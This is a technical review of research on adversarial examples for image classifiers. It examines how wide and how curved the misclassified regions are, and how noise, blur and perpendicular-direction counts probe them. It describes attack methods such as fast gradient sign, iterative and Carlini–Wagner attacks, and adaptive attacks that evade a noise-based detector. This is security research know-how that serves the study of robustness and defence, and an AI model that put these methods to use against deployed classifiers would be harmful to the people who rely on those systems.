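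The ten curves were visibly made of straight pieces. The 4 had the highest score only in a narrow stretch near ε = 0. Beyond it, wrong labels were stable over wide ranges of ε, and the scores grew more extreme. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples occur in "contiguous regions" of the line, "not in fine pockets".

An invented example with three of the ten digits shows why scores that change linearly with ε lead to wide intervals. Let the score for 4 be 10 − 40ε, for 9 be 6 + 20ε and for 3 be −5 + 30ε. The 4 has the highest score at ε = 0, and the 9 overtakes it at ε = 0.067. At ε = 0.25 the 9 leads the 4 by 11 and the 3 by 8.5, which makes it thousands of times more probable than either. The 3 takes over only at ε = 1.1. Two straight lines cross at most once, so each digit can lead over at most one unbroken interval. The scores would have to bend back and forth many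 times for wrong labels to appear in many short intervals with the right label in between.

The guaranteed ball around each point on the line has radius m/L, so the region around the line thickens as the lead m grows. The same reasoning limits what a scan can miss by sampling the line only at certain values of ε. It can miss a correctly classified stretch between two samples only if the stretch is narrow and the lead at both samples is small enough to fall to zero between there and the stretch.

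However, part of this result follows from the architecture. A maxout network's scores are piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so along any line there is a last bend. Past it, every score is a straight line, and the class whose score rises fastest eventually stays highest. Even a network with thousands of tiny pockets of adversarial examples near the data would therefore settle on one label far enough out. The scan is informative between the first wrong label and the point where the image stops looking like a 4, because the architecture does not force the curves to be simple there.

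The published plot shows a single image, so we cannot tell from it how often scans of other images would look different. The model still classified about a tenth of the test images correctly at ε = 0.25. For those images, the boundary may lie farther away, or the line may enter a misclassified region and then return to the correct one.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues later scanned many images in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They moved each MNIST test image along the gradient itself, without taking signs, in steps of L2 length 0.05. For their neural network, the label first changed at an average distance of 1.64. They wanted to locate the boundary, so they measured only the first change of label and not the labels beyond it.

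### An earlier test at two distances

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had already reported a cruder measurement of this kind, over the whole test set. Szegedy and colleagues took the perturbations they had optimised for the three small networks in their noise controls and lengthened them without changing their direction. This raised the average root-mean-square change per pixel from about 0.06 to 0.1. They describe this as a 40% increase, but it is about 67%; a decrease from 0.1 to 0.06 would be 40%.

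Networks A and B learned from the same half of the MNIST training images but had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layers as A and learned from the other half. Each entry in the table gives the error rate, in per cent, before and after the lengthening:

| Perturbations made for | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 → 100 | 26.2 → 98 | 5.9 → 43 |
| B | 6.25 → 96 | 100 → 100 | 5.1 → 22 |
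| C | 8.2 → 27 | 8.2 → 50 | 100 → 100 |

The longer perturbations still always fooled the network they were made for. This is evidence against a shallow adversarial layer, which measurements of the nearest boundary could not rule out. If the layer were shallow, going two-thirds farther would carry the image out the other side and restore the correct label. Thin pockets could explain this result only if the line was inside another pocket at the longer distance, for essentially every image and all three networks.

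The other networks made far more errors on the longer perturbations. For instance, C's error rate on images perturbed for A rose from 5.9% to 43% when the perturbations were lengthened, far above its error rate with Gaussian noise of the same size. The simplest explanation is that C's boundary often lies a little farther along the same line, so a perturbation just long enough to cross A's boundary doesn't reach C's. The increase was largest between A and B, which were trained on the same images.

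Szegedy and colleagues used these results to show that adversarial examples transfer to networks trained on different data. They didn't discuss what the lengthening implies for their suggestion about pockets. The test covers only two distances per image, so some points between them could still be classified correctly. It also counts any wrong label as an error, so the two points may have different wrong labels.

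### How far along the line the digit lasts

An image is an adversarial example only if it has a correct label and the model assigns a different one. At some point along the scanned line, the image no longer shows a 4, so the model's answers beyond that point don't count as misclassifying a digit.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified ε = 0.25 by pointing out that MNIST pixels are nearly binary, each recording "ink" or "no ink". Changes of up to 0.25 leave the two distinguishable, and people can read the resulting digits easily. At ε = 0.5, an attacker could turn both ink and background the same grey, so the part of the scan that concerns recognisable digits ends somewhere below 0.5. Pixel values are also supposed to stay between 0 and 1, but the fast gradient sign formula does not enforce this. Any decrease to a fully black pixel, or increase to a fully white one, takes it out of range, and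 once ε exceeds 1 every pixel is out of range. Tramèr and colleagues clipped MNIST pixels back into range in their attacks.

L2 length is a poor guide to whether a perturbation changes what a person sees in an image. In his guest lecture at Berkeley, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) showed three perturbations with the same L2 length, 3.96. One turned the image into a different digit, a random one left the digit intact, and the third produced something that was not a digit. On a slide, he called this length small and gave 7 as the usual one. Paiton and colleagues likewise found no consistent L2 length at which adversarial changes make CIFAR-10 photographs ambiguous to a person.

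The max norm works better than the L2 norm for digits. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) aims to make ε as large as possible without changing the true label, so as to test the model on as much of the input space as possible. Excluding the 1s, many of which look like 7s, the closest two MNIST digits with different labels are a 4 and a 9 that are 2.83 apart in the L2 norm. That is well under 7, the L2 length of a perturbation with ε = 0.25. In the max norm, the closest such pair is 0.76 apart. No image can be within 0.25 of both members of such a pair, so a limit of 0.25 leaves no doubt about which of these digits an image came from.

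### Confident labels for rubbish

Goodfellow and colleagues use the term "rubbish class" for inputs that a person would not assign to any of the categories. A good classifier should give these inputs a low probability for every class. A linear model instead gives some class a high probability, because its scores become more extreme with distance from the training data. On this view, confident predictions at the far ends of the line scan are expected, and it should be possible to find similar inputs without a scan.

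"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested models trained on MNIST with 10,000 images of Gaussian static with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel. It counted an error whenever a model assigned any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The error rate was 59.8% for the linear softmax classifier and zero for the RBF network. A convolutional maxout network trained on CIFAR-10 made errors on 93.4% of 1,000 colour images of static.

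In 2014, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used an evolutionary search to produce unrecognisable images that networks labelled with near-certainty. They sought images for particular classes, which is harder than finding an image that the network assigns confidently to any class. False positives on random noise were spread very unevenly across classes. The MNIST maxout network classified 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% were classified as frogs, and none as airplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. A single gradient step from random noise towards a chosen class succeeded 75.3% of the time on average across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

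From these tests and the line scan, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models built from linear parts behave sensibly only on "a very thin manifold" around the training data, and that most of the input space consists of adversarial and rubbish examples. The 2013 conjecture was that such errors were rare. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Szegedy and colleagues were talking about images drawn from the data or from small neighbourhoods of it, and Gaussian static does not come from either. A standard Gaussian number falls between 0 and 1 only about a third of the time, so most of the pixels in the MNIST static had values that no stored image could contain.

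One can train a network to reject such inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, but a fast gradient sign step from the noise still fooled it. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) adds a "dustbin" class for inputs that belong to none of the original classes. Its plots show dustbin regions around an image where an ordinary network had large areas of wrong labels.

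### Adding a second direction

A region that extends far along one line could still be very thin in other directions. In a 2016 book chapter, *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow extended the line scan to two dimensions. Each of their plots shows a flat slice through the input space, centred on the original image. The horizontal axis is the fast gradient sign direction, and the vertical axis is a random direction perpendicular to it. Each point on a grid in the slice is coloured by the class the model predicts there. Researchers call these church window plots because they look like stained glass.

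In a typical plot, the label changes along the adversarial axis, at a nearly straight boundary, and varies little along the random axis. The wrong label fills much of one side of the plot, whereas a needle-shaped region would appear as a thin horizontal streak. Goodfellow's Berkeley lecture also included slices with two random axes, with the caption that adversarial examples are not noise.

Later studies used other axes and found similar results. The dustbin study took each adversarial direction from the fast gradient sign method or from DeepFool, an attack that searches for a short path to the boundary, and paired it with four random directions. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019) compared a random direction with three attack directions on a CIFAR-10 network with 90% accuracy. The boundary was much farther from the image in the random direction than in the attack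 directions, which quickly led into large misclassified regions.

Ford and colleagues drew slices through three points: a clean image, an error found by adding Gaussian noise, and an error found by an attack. In their CIFAR-10 example, the attack's error was 0.159 from the clean image, while the noise had a typical length of 2.22, about 14 times as long. Both errors lay in a single connected region that looked like a half-space at the scale of the plot. The attack's error differed from the other points in the region only in being closer to the clean image. An appendix contains more complicated slices.

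Tramèr and colleagues cite the 2016 chapter when they write that adversarial examples form a space that is "at least two-dimensional". This is true in the strict sense even without the plots, because every adversarial example with a positive margin has a full-dimensional ball of other adversarial examples around it, however small. The plots also show that the region is wide on the scale of the perturbation. Suppose the model misclassifies two points that are both a distance s along the adversarial axis, one s up the random axis and the other s down it. The dot product of the two perturbations is s² − s² = 0, so they are perpendicular. If the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the adversarial axis, each needs to be only √2, or about 1.4, times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation along that axis.

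If slices along many random directions all look alike, the region is probably wide in most directions. But random slices would almost never include the few directions in which the region might be thin. The random slices that Fawzi and colleagues drew to judge curvature have the same limitation.

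## Random noise added to adversarial images

A slice through the input space covers only one or two directions, while Gaussian noise moves an image in all directions at once. The 2013 controls added this noise only to clean images. Adding it to an adversarial image tests how robust the wrong label is to random changes.

Suppose the wrong label applies only inside a ball of radius ρ centred on the adversarial image, and the correct label everywhere around it. Once the typical length of the noise, σ√d, exceeds ρ, nearly every noisy copy lands outside the ball and is labelled correctly. If ρ were a tenth as long as the attacker's perturbation, noise just over a tenth as long as the perturbation would undo the attack.

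### Noise and blur on four MNIST networks

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) tried adding a small amount of noise as a defence, hoping it would push an adversarial image out of the network's "blind-spots", which they "initially assumed to be small and localized". They trained four networks on MNIST: two fully connected networks with hidden layers of 100 and 200 units, one built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input), and a convolutional network. Their adversarial digits fooled each network at least 99.6% of the time.

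Gu and Rigazio made these digits with the 2013 attack, which balances the length of the perturbation against the model's loss. Szegedy's group tuned that balance for every image, but Gu and Rigazio chose one setting per network, strong enough to fool the network on 99% of the images. A setting that works on the most resistant digits will push many of the others farther past the boundary than necessary, so noise is less likely to change their wrong labels.

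The average distortion was between 0.084 and 0.098. The published formula is a mean of squares with no square root, but the values are close to the root-mean-square distortions from 2013, so the root was probably left out by mistake. If so, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is about as large as the perturbation.

For the convolutional network, noise of this strength recovered more than 35% of the adversarial digits and slightly reduced accuracy on clean ones. Gu and Rigazio added the noise to the hidden layers as well as to the image, so the result does not measure the input space alone. A disturbance in a hidden layer may not correspond to any change in the image. They also averaged the network's predictions over 20 noisy runs, so a digit whose noisy copies return to the correct class 30% of the time would usually count as not recovered.

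Blurring the image recovered more digits. The table gives error rates in per cent for two sizes of blur, measured in pixels:

| Network | Clean, no blur | Clean, 5 | Clean, 11 | Adversarial, no blur | Adversarial, 5 | Adversarial, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units per layer | 1.8 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 99.9 | 43.5 | 62.8 |
| 200 units per layer | 1.6 | 2.5 | 14.8 | 99.9 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| Autoencoder-based | 2.0 | 3.2 | 16.6 | 99.6 | 68.3 | 78.8 |
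| Convolutional | 0.9 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 100 | 53.8 | 43.8 |

Blur restores the correct label for more than half of the digits in two of the networks, but this does not show that adversarial regions are small pockets, because blur does not change the image at random. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so blurring an adversarial image gives the blurred original plus the blurred perturbation. If the perturbation alternates between lighter and darker from pixel to pixel, averaging cancels most of it and leaves the pen strokes largely intact. The image then moves back towards the original, and would do so even if the adversarial region extended indefinitely beyond the boundary. Gu and Rigazio also took the success of blur as a sign that adversarial perturbations consist mostly of fine detail.

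They got even better results from a separate autoencoder, which also applies a directed correction. It was trained to turn adversarial digits back into the originals, and it fixed at least 90% of the errors. When they attacked the autoencoder and the classifier as a single network, roughly half the original distortion was enough to cause errors.

*Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* (2020) found the same contrast between noise and blur in attacks on a face detector. On 32 attacked images, the detector's average confidence was 0.187 after noise with a standard deviation of 10, but 0.817 after a slight blur. On clean images, it was about 0.9 after either treatment.

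Gu and Rigazio concluded that the blind spots are "relatively large, in input space volume, and locally continuous". A short argument supports the claim about volume. Gaussian noise is densest at its centre, so the smallest region that holds half of the noisy copies is a ball around the adversarial image with a radius close to σ√d. If half the noisy copies keep a wrong label when the noise is as long as the perturbation, the wrongly labelled points around the image have at least the volume of a ball that reaches to the original image. This doesn't show that those points form one connected region. The claim that the blind spots are "locally continuous" needs no experiment, because it follows from the continuity of the scores.

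### Probing with noise of many strengths

Tabacof and Valle measured this more systematically in 2015, using only noise on the image. Their attack looks for the distortion D that minimises

‖D‖ + C · H(p, pᴬ)

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. H is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the chosen wrong label a low probability, and C sets the balance between the two terms. In *Exploring Adversarial Images in Deep Neural Networks*, the master's dissertation that grew out of this work, Tabacof (2017) specifies the first term as the squared L2 length.

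If C is too small, the distortion stays small but fails to fool the network. The procedure therefore starts with a tiny C and doubles it until the attack succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between a value that fails and one that succeeds, until the two are closer than a set tolerance, and keeps the last distortion that worked. It solves the minimisation for each C with L-BFGS-B, a version of the 2013 algorithm. This search tends to stop just inside the region of the chosen label, whereas the fixed setting used by Gu and Rigazio could go far past the boundary.

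They attacked three models: a logistic regression on MNIST (a linear classifier with an error rate of about 7.5%), a convolutional network on MNIST (0.8% error), and OverFeat on ImageNet. They made 125 adversarial images for each model. On MNIST, these came from 125 correctly classified test digits, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as its target. On ImageNet, they came from only 25 photographs, five from each of five classes such as "ambulance" and "banana", with five wrong targets per photograph. The 125 ImageNet cases are therefore less independent than cases from 125 separate photographs would be.

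They then added noise to each adversarial image and, separately, to its original. The variance of the noise was λ times the variance of the distortion's pixel values, with λ ranging from 2⁻⁵ to 2⁵. The standard deviation of the noise therefore ranged from 0.18 to 5.7 times that of the distortion. At each level they drew 100 noise samples per image and recorded whether the network gave the original label, the adversarial label or another one.

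### Where the noise was centred

The formula gives the noise the same mean as the distortion rather than a mean of zero, which could bias the test. If the attack had brightened the image overall, the noise would brighten every copy again, pushing it farther in the direction of the attack. For a distortion with mean μ and standard deviation s, the constant part of the noise moves the image in that direction by a fraction μ²/(μ² + s²) of the distortion's length.

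Tabacof and Valle report average distortions, on a scale from 0 to 255, of 30.7 for logistic regression, 27.5 for the convolutional network and 118.4 for OverFeat. The OverFeat examples were almost indistinguishable from the originals, even though a photograph with every pixel raised by 118 levels would look washed out.

The likely explanation is a conversion error in the reported figures. OverFeat takes pixel values with a fixed average subtracted. Felix (2015) gives this average as 118.380948 in a Torch7 forum post, *How to do normalization on pretrained imagenet models?* Converting the distortion back to the 0–255 scale as though it were an image would add this number to its true mean of about zero. The MNIST figures probably come from the same error, since the average MNIST pixel is about 33 on this scale, but the match is looser.

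If this is right, the true means were close to 0 for OverFeat, −3 for logistic regression and −6 for the convolutional network. The bias would be negligible for OverFeat. For the MNIST models, it would push the image deeper by about 2% and 6% of the distortion's length. If the noise instead had the reported means, it would push the MNIST images deeper by 74% and 59% of that length, and we would expect the wrong labels to survive. The stability of the clean images is evidence against this, because the same shift would have pushed them towards the boundary.

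Clipping is a second possible source of bias. Tabacof and Valle clipped pixel values to the valid range and found that this had little effect on the noise statistics. That is more plausible for photographs than for MNIST digits, because many MNIST pixels are black and can only get brighter.

### What stayed and what came back

Removing every adversarial label took noise considerably stronger than the distortion that had created the adversarial images, especially for OverFeat. Tabacof and Valle concluded that adversarial images are "not necessarily isolated, spurious points" and that many of them lie in relatively dense (that is, filled) regions. Later papers cited this conclusion without the hedges. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), for example, stated that Tabacof and Valle had demonstrated empirically that adversarial examples are not isolated points.

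The original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones at the same noise level. Tabacof and Valle took this to mean that the adversarial regions, though not isolated, are less well behaved than those around correctly classified images.

Individual cases differed widely, which the averages don't show. Some adversarial labels persisted at every noise level, while others changed at low levels. In most ImageNet cases, either all 100 noisy copies at a given noise level kept their starting label or all of them lost it. On MNIST, the proportion that kept it varied smoothly from case to case.

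Weak noise returned adversarial images to the correct class more often for logistic regression than for the convolutional network trained on the same digits, but under strong noise more of the logistic regression images remained adversarial.

Tabacof and Valle also tested noise drawn at random from the distortion's own pixel values. This noise has the same variance as Gaussian noise at λ = 1 but heavier tails, and so more extreme values. On ImageNet, it changed the labels of more images, both adversarial and original, than Gaussian noise did. On MNIST, the two kinds of noise had similar effects.

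### The same test at a flat boundary

The geometry that keeps random noise from pushing a clean image across a nearby flat boundary also keeps it from pushing an adversarial image back, so the adversarial image stays misclassified. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves this for clean images when the boundary is only locally flat.

Put an adversarial image at depth δ beyond a flat boundary and add noise with standard deviation σ per pixel. The formula for a clean image, with δ as the distance to the boundary, gives the probability that the image returns to the correct side:

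Φ(−δ/σ).

If the distortion has length r, noise of the same length has standard deviation σ = r/√d in each of the d inputs. If the attack overshot the boundary by a distance δ = r/10, then δ/σ = √d/10. This ratio is 2.8 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, so 0.3% of the noisy copies cross back over the boundary. It is 38 for OverFeat's 146,523 inputs, so practically none do.

The next table gives the return probability for three depths, at λ = 1 and at the strongest noise in the experiment, λ = 32:

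| Depth as a share of r | MNIST, λ = 1 | MNIST, λ = 32 | OverFeat, λ = 1 | OverFeat, λ = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 31% | 10⁻³²⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1% | 39% | 48% | 0.006% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 50% | 35% | 47% |

An overshoot past the boundary that is too small to matter on MNIST lets an OverFeat image keep its adversarial label under almost all noise of equal length. Adversarial labels could therefore persist more on ImageNet solely because its images have more pixels, even if the regions have the same shape. Small changes in where the optimiser stops also have large effects on survival rates. Tabacof and Valle don't report how far past the boundary their images lay, so their survival rates can't be converted into widths.

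The calculation also shows that much of the contrast with clean images could arise if both regions were perfect half-spaces. Even at λ = 32, noise would push a clean digit at distance r from the same boundary across it less than once in a million times, because the clean digit is ten times as far from the boundary as an adversarial digit with a 10% overshoot.

Logistic regression is the only model in the study whose boundaries between pairs of classes are flat by construction, and its results match what flat boundaries predict. When the search for an adversarial image stops just past the boundary, even weak noise moves some copies of the image back across it. As the noise grows, the fraction that crosses back approaches one half but can't exceed it, so many copies keep the adversarial label, though some move into a third class.

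The survival of noisy copies rules out the ball-shaped pocket whose radius is a small fraction of the distortion's length, but not a region that is narrow in every pixel direction. One example is a cube centred on an OverFeat adversarial image, with each face 5σ from the image. A noisy copy leaves the cube only if at least one of its 146,523 pixel changes exceeds 5σ, and about 92% of the copies stay inside. At λ = 1, the cube's corners are five times the distortion's length from the image, so its volume is enormous, as the argument about volume requires. But an attacker who moved from the image along a single pixel axis would leave the cube after only 1.3% of the distortion's length.

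### When every noisy copy leaves

Some of the ImageNet results are incompatible with a flat boundary. Noise centred on zero can carry at most half of the copies across a flat boundary, but in some cases all 100 copies lost the adversarial label. Corners between several classes could explain part of this, but a small amount of curvature is enough to explain it.

Suppose the boundary curves around the adversarial region, closing in as one moves sideways from the image. Noise of length R moves the image only about σ perpendicular to the boundary, but almost R sideways. At that distance, a boundary with average curvature κ over all sideways directions has moved in by about κR²/2. The noisy copy falls outside the region if this shift exceeds the depth δ.

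For R = r and δ = r/10, this happens when κ exceeds 0.2/r, meaning the radius of curvature is less than five times the distortion's length. At λ = 32, a radius less than 160 times that length is enough, because the inward shift grows with the square of the noise length. Strong noise can therefore push every noisy copy out of a region that looks almost flat in a slice.

This would also explain why the ImageNet cases were all-or-nothing and the MNIST cases were not. The inward shift is nearly the same for every noisy copy, and only the small perpendicular component varies. For OverFeat at λ = 1, that component is about r/383, so either almost all of the copies leave or almost none do, unless the shift matches the depth to within about 1% of r. On MNIST the component is about r/28, which allows intermediate results over a much wider range.

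The bend is in the same direction as the curvature Paiton and colleagues later found in ordinarily trained networks, where boundaries curve away from the clean image on average. But Tabacof and Valle did not measure curvature, and a general change in how the network responds to noisy photographs could have similar effects.

The heavy-tailed noise is further evidence against a perfectly flat boundary. The component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary is a weighted sum of many independent pixel changes. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual changes, unless a few pixels have most of the weight. Two kinds of noise with the same variance should then push images across a flat boundary equally often. On ImageNet they didn't, so either a few pixels do have most of the weight or the network responds non-linearly to isolated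 extreme values.

### How the attack affects survival

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) compared attacks directly in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They defined the destruction rate of a transformation as the fraction of adversarial images that it returns to the correct class, counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. They applied noise, blur, JPEG compression and changes of brightness and contrast to adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the Inception v3 network. No pixel in the adversarial images differed from the original by more than 16 levels out of 255.

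Images from the fast gradient sign method survived best, and those from an iterative attack that targets the class the network rates least likely survived worst. Noise, blur or JPEG compression could destroy as many as 80 to 90% of the images from iterative attacks. Changes of brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the images from the fast method and from a simpler iterative attack. All the attacks were on the same network, so the large difference between methods reflects where in the network's adversarial regions each attack leaves the image.

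A high confidence in the wrong label doesn't guarantee a secure position. In a related experiment, Kurakin and his co-authors printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. The first row of results below uses randomly chosen images. The second uses only images for which the network had been at least 80% confident in the wrong label:

| Images | Fast method | Basic iterative | Least-likely class |
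|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| Confidently misclassified | 5.1% | 60.0% | 87.5% |

For both iterative attacks, the destruction rate was higher among the confidently misclassified images. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that these attacks reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel changes that the camera does not preserve. Photographing a print blurs and distorts the image as well as adding noise, so these rates are weaker evidence about the regions than rates measured with pure noise would be.

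An attack that stops as soon as it succeeds produces especially fragile images. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works. They turned an MNIST image of a 0 into nine adversarial images, one for each of the other digits, and drew 10,000 random points from a small cube around each. The network classified most of these points as 0. They concluded that adversarial images lie close to the boundary. But if the boundary were flat, at most half of the points would fall on the other side, however close the adversarial image was. Since most of them did, the boundary must also bend around the adversarial image.

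They used this result to build a classifier that draws random points from a cube around the input and returns the most common label. They made the cube as large as possible without reducing accuracy on clean validation images, and accuracy on clean test images was also unchanged. The success rate of targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks fell from 100% to less than 20% on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. This confirms the contrast that Tabacof and Valle found, since noise that doesn't change the labels of clean images removes most of the adversarial labels. When the attacker doubled the perturbations to move the images deeper into the adversarial regions, the success rate on MNIST rose to as much as 64%. Many of the regions therefore extend well beyond the point where the attack normally stops.

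### A difference that distance does not explain

The instability of adversarial images would reveal little about the shape of the regions if it arose only because the images lie close to a boundary. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) tested adversarial images that, by their measurements, were no closer to a boundary than the clean ones. Their attack, PGD, used its full budget instead of stopping at the boundary, and on average the path from the original image crossed into the wrong class after 43% of its length.

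Adding noise to an adversarial CIFAR-10 image tended to raise the score of the true class relative to that of the wrong one, while adding it to a clean image changed the class scores in no particular direction. A statistical test based on this shift flagged 99.1% of the adversarial images for a wide residual network and 0.2% of the clean ones. A second classifier used the same shifts to predict the true class, which raised accuracy on adversarial images from 2.6% to 92.7%.

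The shift was usually too small to change the label. As the noise grew, the average probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other alternative, but it never became the highest. This may be why Gu and Rigazio, who looked only at the final label, found that noise worked so poorly as a remedy.

Roth and colleagues also averaged the probability of the true class over many slices, each containing the adversarial direction and a random direction perpendicular to it. In the average, the adversarial image lies inside a cone, and the true class becomes more probable with distance from the cone's axis on either side. This fits the other evidence that the boundary bends around the adversarial region. But the average shows probabilities, not labels, so it doesn't mean that the adversarial image sits in a narrow pocket surrounded by correctly classified images.

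Some adversarial images do not react to noise in this way. When the attacker computed each step from an average over 100 noisy copies, the detection rate for the wide residual network fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, while false alarms on clean images rose to 4.5%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) criticises the test for relying on the common misconception that peculiarities of examples made by standard attacks can be used to detect all adversarial examples. The attacks in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) also average over Gaussian noise, and the resulting images remained adversarial under noise much more often than those from ordinary attacks. They also remained adversarial more often after rotation, blur and JPEG compression, although the attacks had averaged only over noise.

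## Counting perpendicular adversarial directions

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues tried to count the separate directions that lead from a correctly classified image to a wrong label, which noise tests and slice plots don't do. They looked for mutually perpendicular perturbations, each within a maximum length ε and each able to fool the model when added to the image on its own.

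Counting only perpendicular perturbations excludes near-copies. An attacker can make endless variants of one successful perturbation by changing it slightly, but in an input space of d dimensions, at most d perturbations can be perpendicular to one another. An adversarial subspace is the span of the successful ones, which is everything an attacker can make by adding and subtracting multiples of them, though some points in the span may not fool the model.

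### Sharing the gradient among several directions

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the image. Adding a small perturbation r raises the loss by about g·r. The loss rises fastest in the direction of g, but it hardly changes in any direction perpendicular to g, because g·r is zero there. To get several mutually perpendicular directions that all raise the loss, the attacker therefore has to turn each of them partly away from g.

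When a cube is balanced on one corner, the three edges that meet at that corner are perpendicular to one another and climb at the same angle. If the gradient points straight up, an edge of length 1 rises by 1/√3, or about 0.58, along the gradient. With k dimensions instead of three, each edge rises by 1/√k.

Call the cosine of the angle between a direction and the gradient its alignment. The lemma behind the method states that the largest number of perpendicular unit vectors with alignment of at least α is

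k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d),

where the brackets mean rounding down.

To prove this, suppose k perpendicular unit vectors each have alignment of at least α, so that g has a component of at least α‖g‖ along each. By Pythagoras, the squares of these components add up to at most ‖g‖², so kα² ≤ 1 and k can't exceed 1/α². It also can't exceed d. To reach the limit, we can rotate k perpendicular axes together until the gradient lies along their diagonal, as with the cube. Each axis then has alignment 1/√k, which is at least α because k ≤ 1/α².

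For α = 1/2, the lemma allows four directions. If the gradient points along the first axis of a four-dimensional space, these four vectors will do:

- ½(1, 1, 1, 1)
- ½(1, 1, −1, −1)
- ½(1, −1, 1, −1)
- ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

Each vector has length 1 and a first coordinate of 1/2, and the dot product of any two is zero. In four dimensions, no fifth vector can be perpendicular to all of them. A larger space would contain such a vector, but it would have no component along the gradient.

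Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues call this the gradient-aligned method. It needs one gradient per image. The attacker uses the linear approximation to build the perpendicular vectors, scales each to length ε, adds it to the image and checks the network's label. A direction counts as adversarial only if the network misclassifies the resulting image.

### From a budget to a count

Suppose a perturbation has to raise the loss by γ to change the label. A perturbation of length ε and alignment α raises it by about εα‖g‖, so the required alignment is

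α = γ/(ε‖g‖).

Substituting this into the lemma gives about (ε‖g‖/γ)² directions, up to the limit d. For example, if the loss must rise by γ = 3, the gradient has length ‖g‖ = 4 and the budget is ε = 3, then α = 1/4 and there are 16 directions. Doubling the budget raises the count to 64.

The paper prints α upside down, as ε‖g‖/γ, and also appears to reverse the dependence when explaining it. The printed value can't be right because it exceeds 1 whenever the budget is more than enough for a single direction, and no alignment can exceed 1. It would also make the count fall as the budget grows, although every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. The error does not affect the lemma or its proof.

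### Counts on MNIST

The main experiments used pairs of networks trained on MNIST. The researchers built perturbations for one network, the source, and tested which of them also fooled the other, the target. They also drew random points from the span of the perturbations and recorded how often these fooled each network. With an L2 budget of 5, the averages were:

| Networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random points that fool the source | Random points that fool the target |
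|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The paper's abstract reports that adversarial examples span a contiguous subspace of about 25 dimensions. That figure, 24.87 in the first row, counts only the directions that transfer between one pair of fully connected networks at one perturbation budget. The source network itself had about 44 adversarial directions, and the convolutional pair shared about two. The figure of 25 is therefore the larger of the two transfer results and does not give the dimension of adversarial subspaces in general.

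When 44 perpendicular directions share the gradient equally, each has an alignment of only 1/√44, or 0.15, with the gradient and is about 81° away from it. That alignment is still about four times the typical value for a random direction, which is 1/28 for an MNIST digit.

A perturbation of length 5 is several times longer than the shortest ones that fool such networks. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, it changes each by 0.18, which leaves a digit legible. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers moved 3s and 7s by a length of 4 along the difference between the two classes' average images. The digits remained easy to recognize, though some had a faint image of the other digit behind them.

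Perpendicular perturbations may not stay perpendicular when pixels are clipped to their valid range. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are fully black or fully white. These pixels can change in only one direction, so clipping removes about half of the changes to them. If the changes are roughly Gaussian, clipping leaves two perpendicular perturbations about 78° apart and shortens each by nearly a quarter. Their directions would still be clearly distinct, but the lemma would no longer describe them exactly.

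### A cone of directions

Calling these directions a "subspace" overstates what the experiment can show. A linear subspace that contains a perturbation r also contains −r. But if r raises the loss, then to a first approximation −r lowers it and moves the image deeper into its own class. So −r is usually not adversarial, unless the boundary of another class lies on that side.

If the boundary is flat and several perturbations of length ε each cross it, then any sum of them with positive weights also crosses it once rescaled to length ε. A set closed under these rescaled sums is a cone.

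The difference matters for the random points in the table. If the boundary is flat, and each of 44 perpendicular directions only just reaches it at length ε, then Gaussian weights give points that are as likely to go against the gradient as with it, since half the weights are negative on average. Only about 16% of such points at length ε would cross the boundary. No choice of length could raise the figure above 50%, because for every point that crosses, its mirror image does not.

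Mixtures of the 44 original directions with positive weights would all cross the boundary. If the weights are the absolute values of Gaussian numbers, a mixture of length ε moves the image about 0.8ε along the gradient, whereas a step of the same length in any one of the original directions moves it only 0.15ε. The reported 99% is therefore expected if the weights are positive, and impossible if they have mixed signs and the boundary is roughly flat. The points probably came from the cone of positive mixtures, so the result provides little evidence about the rest of the span.

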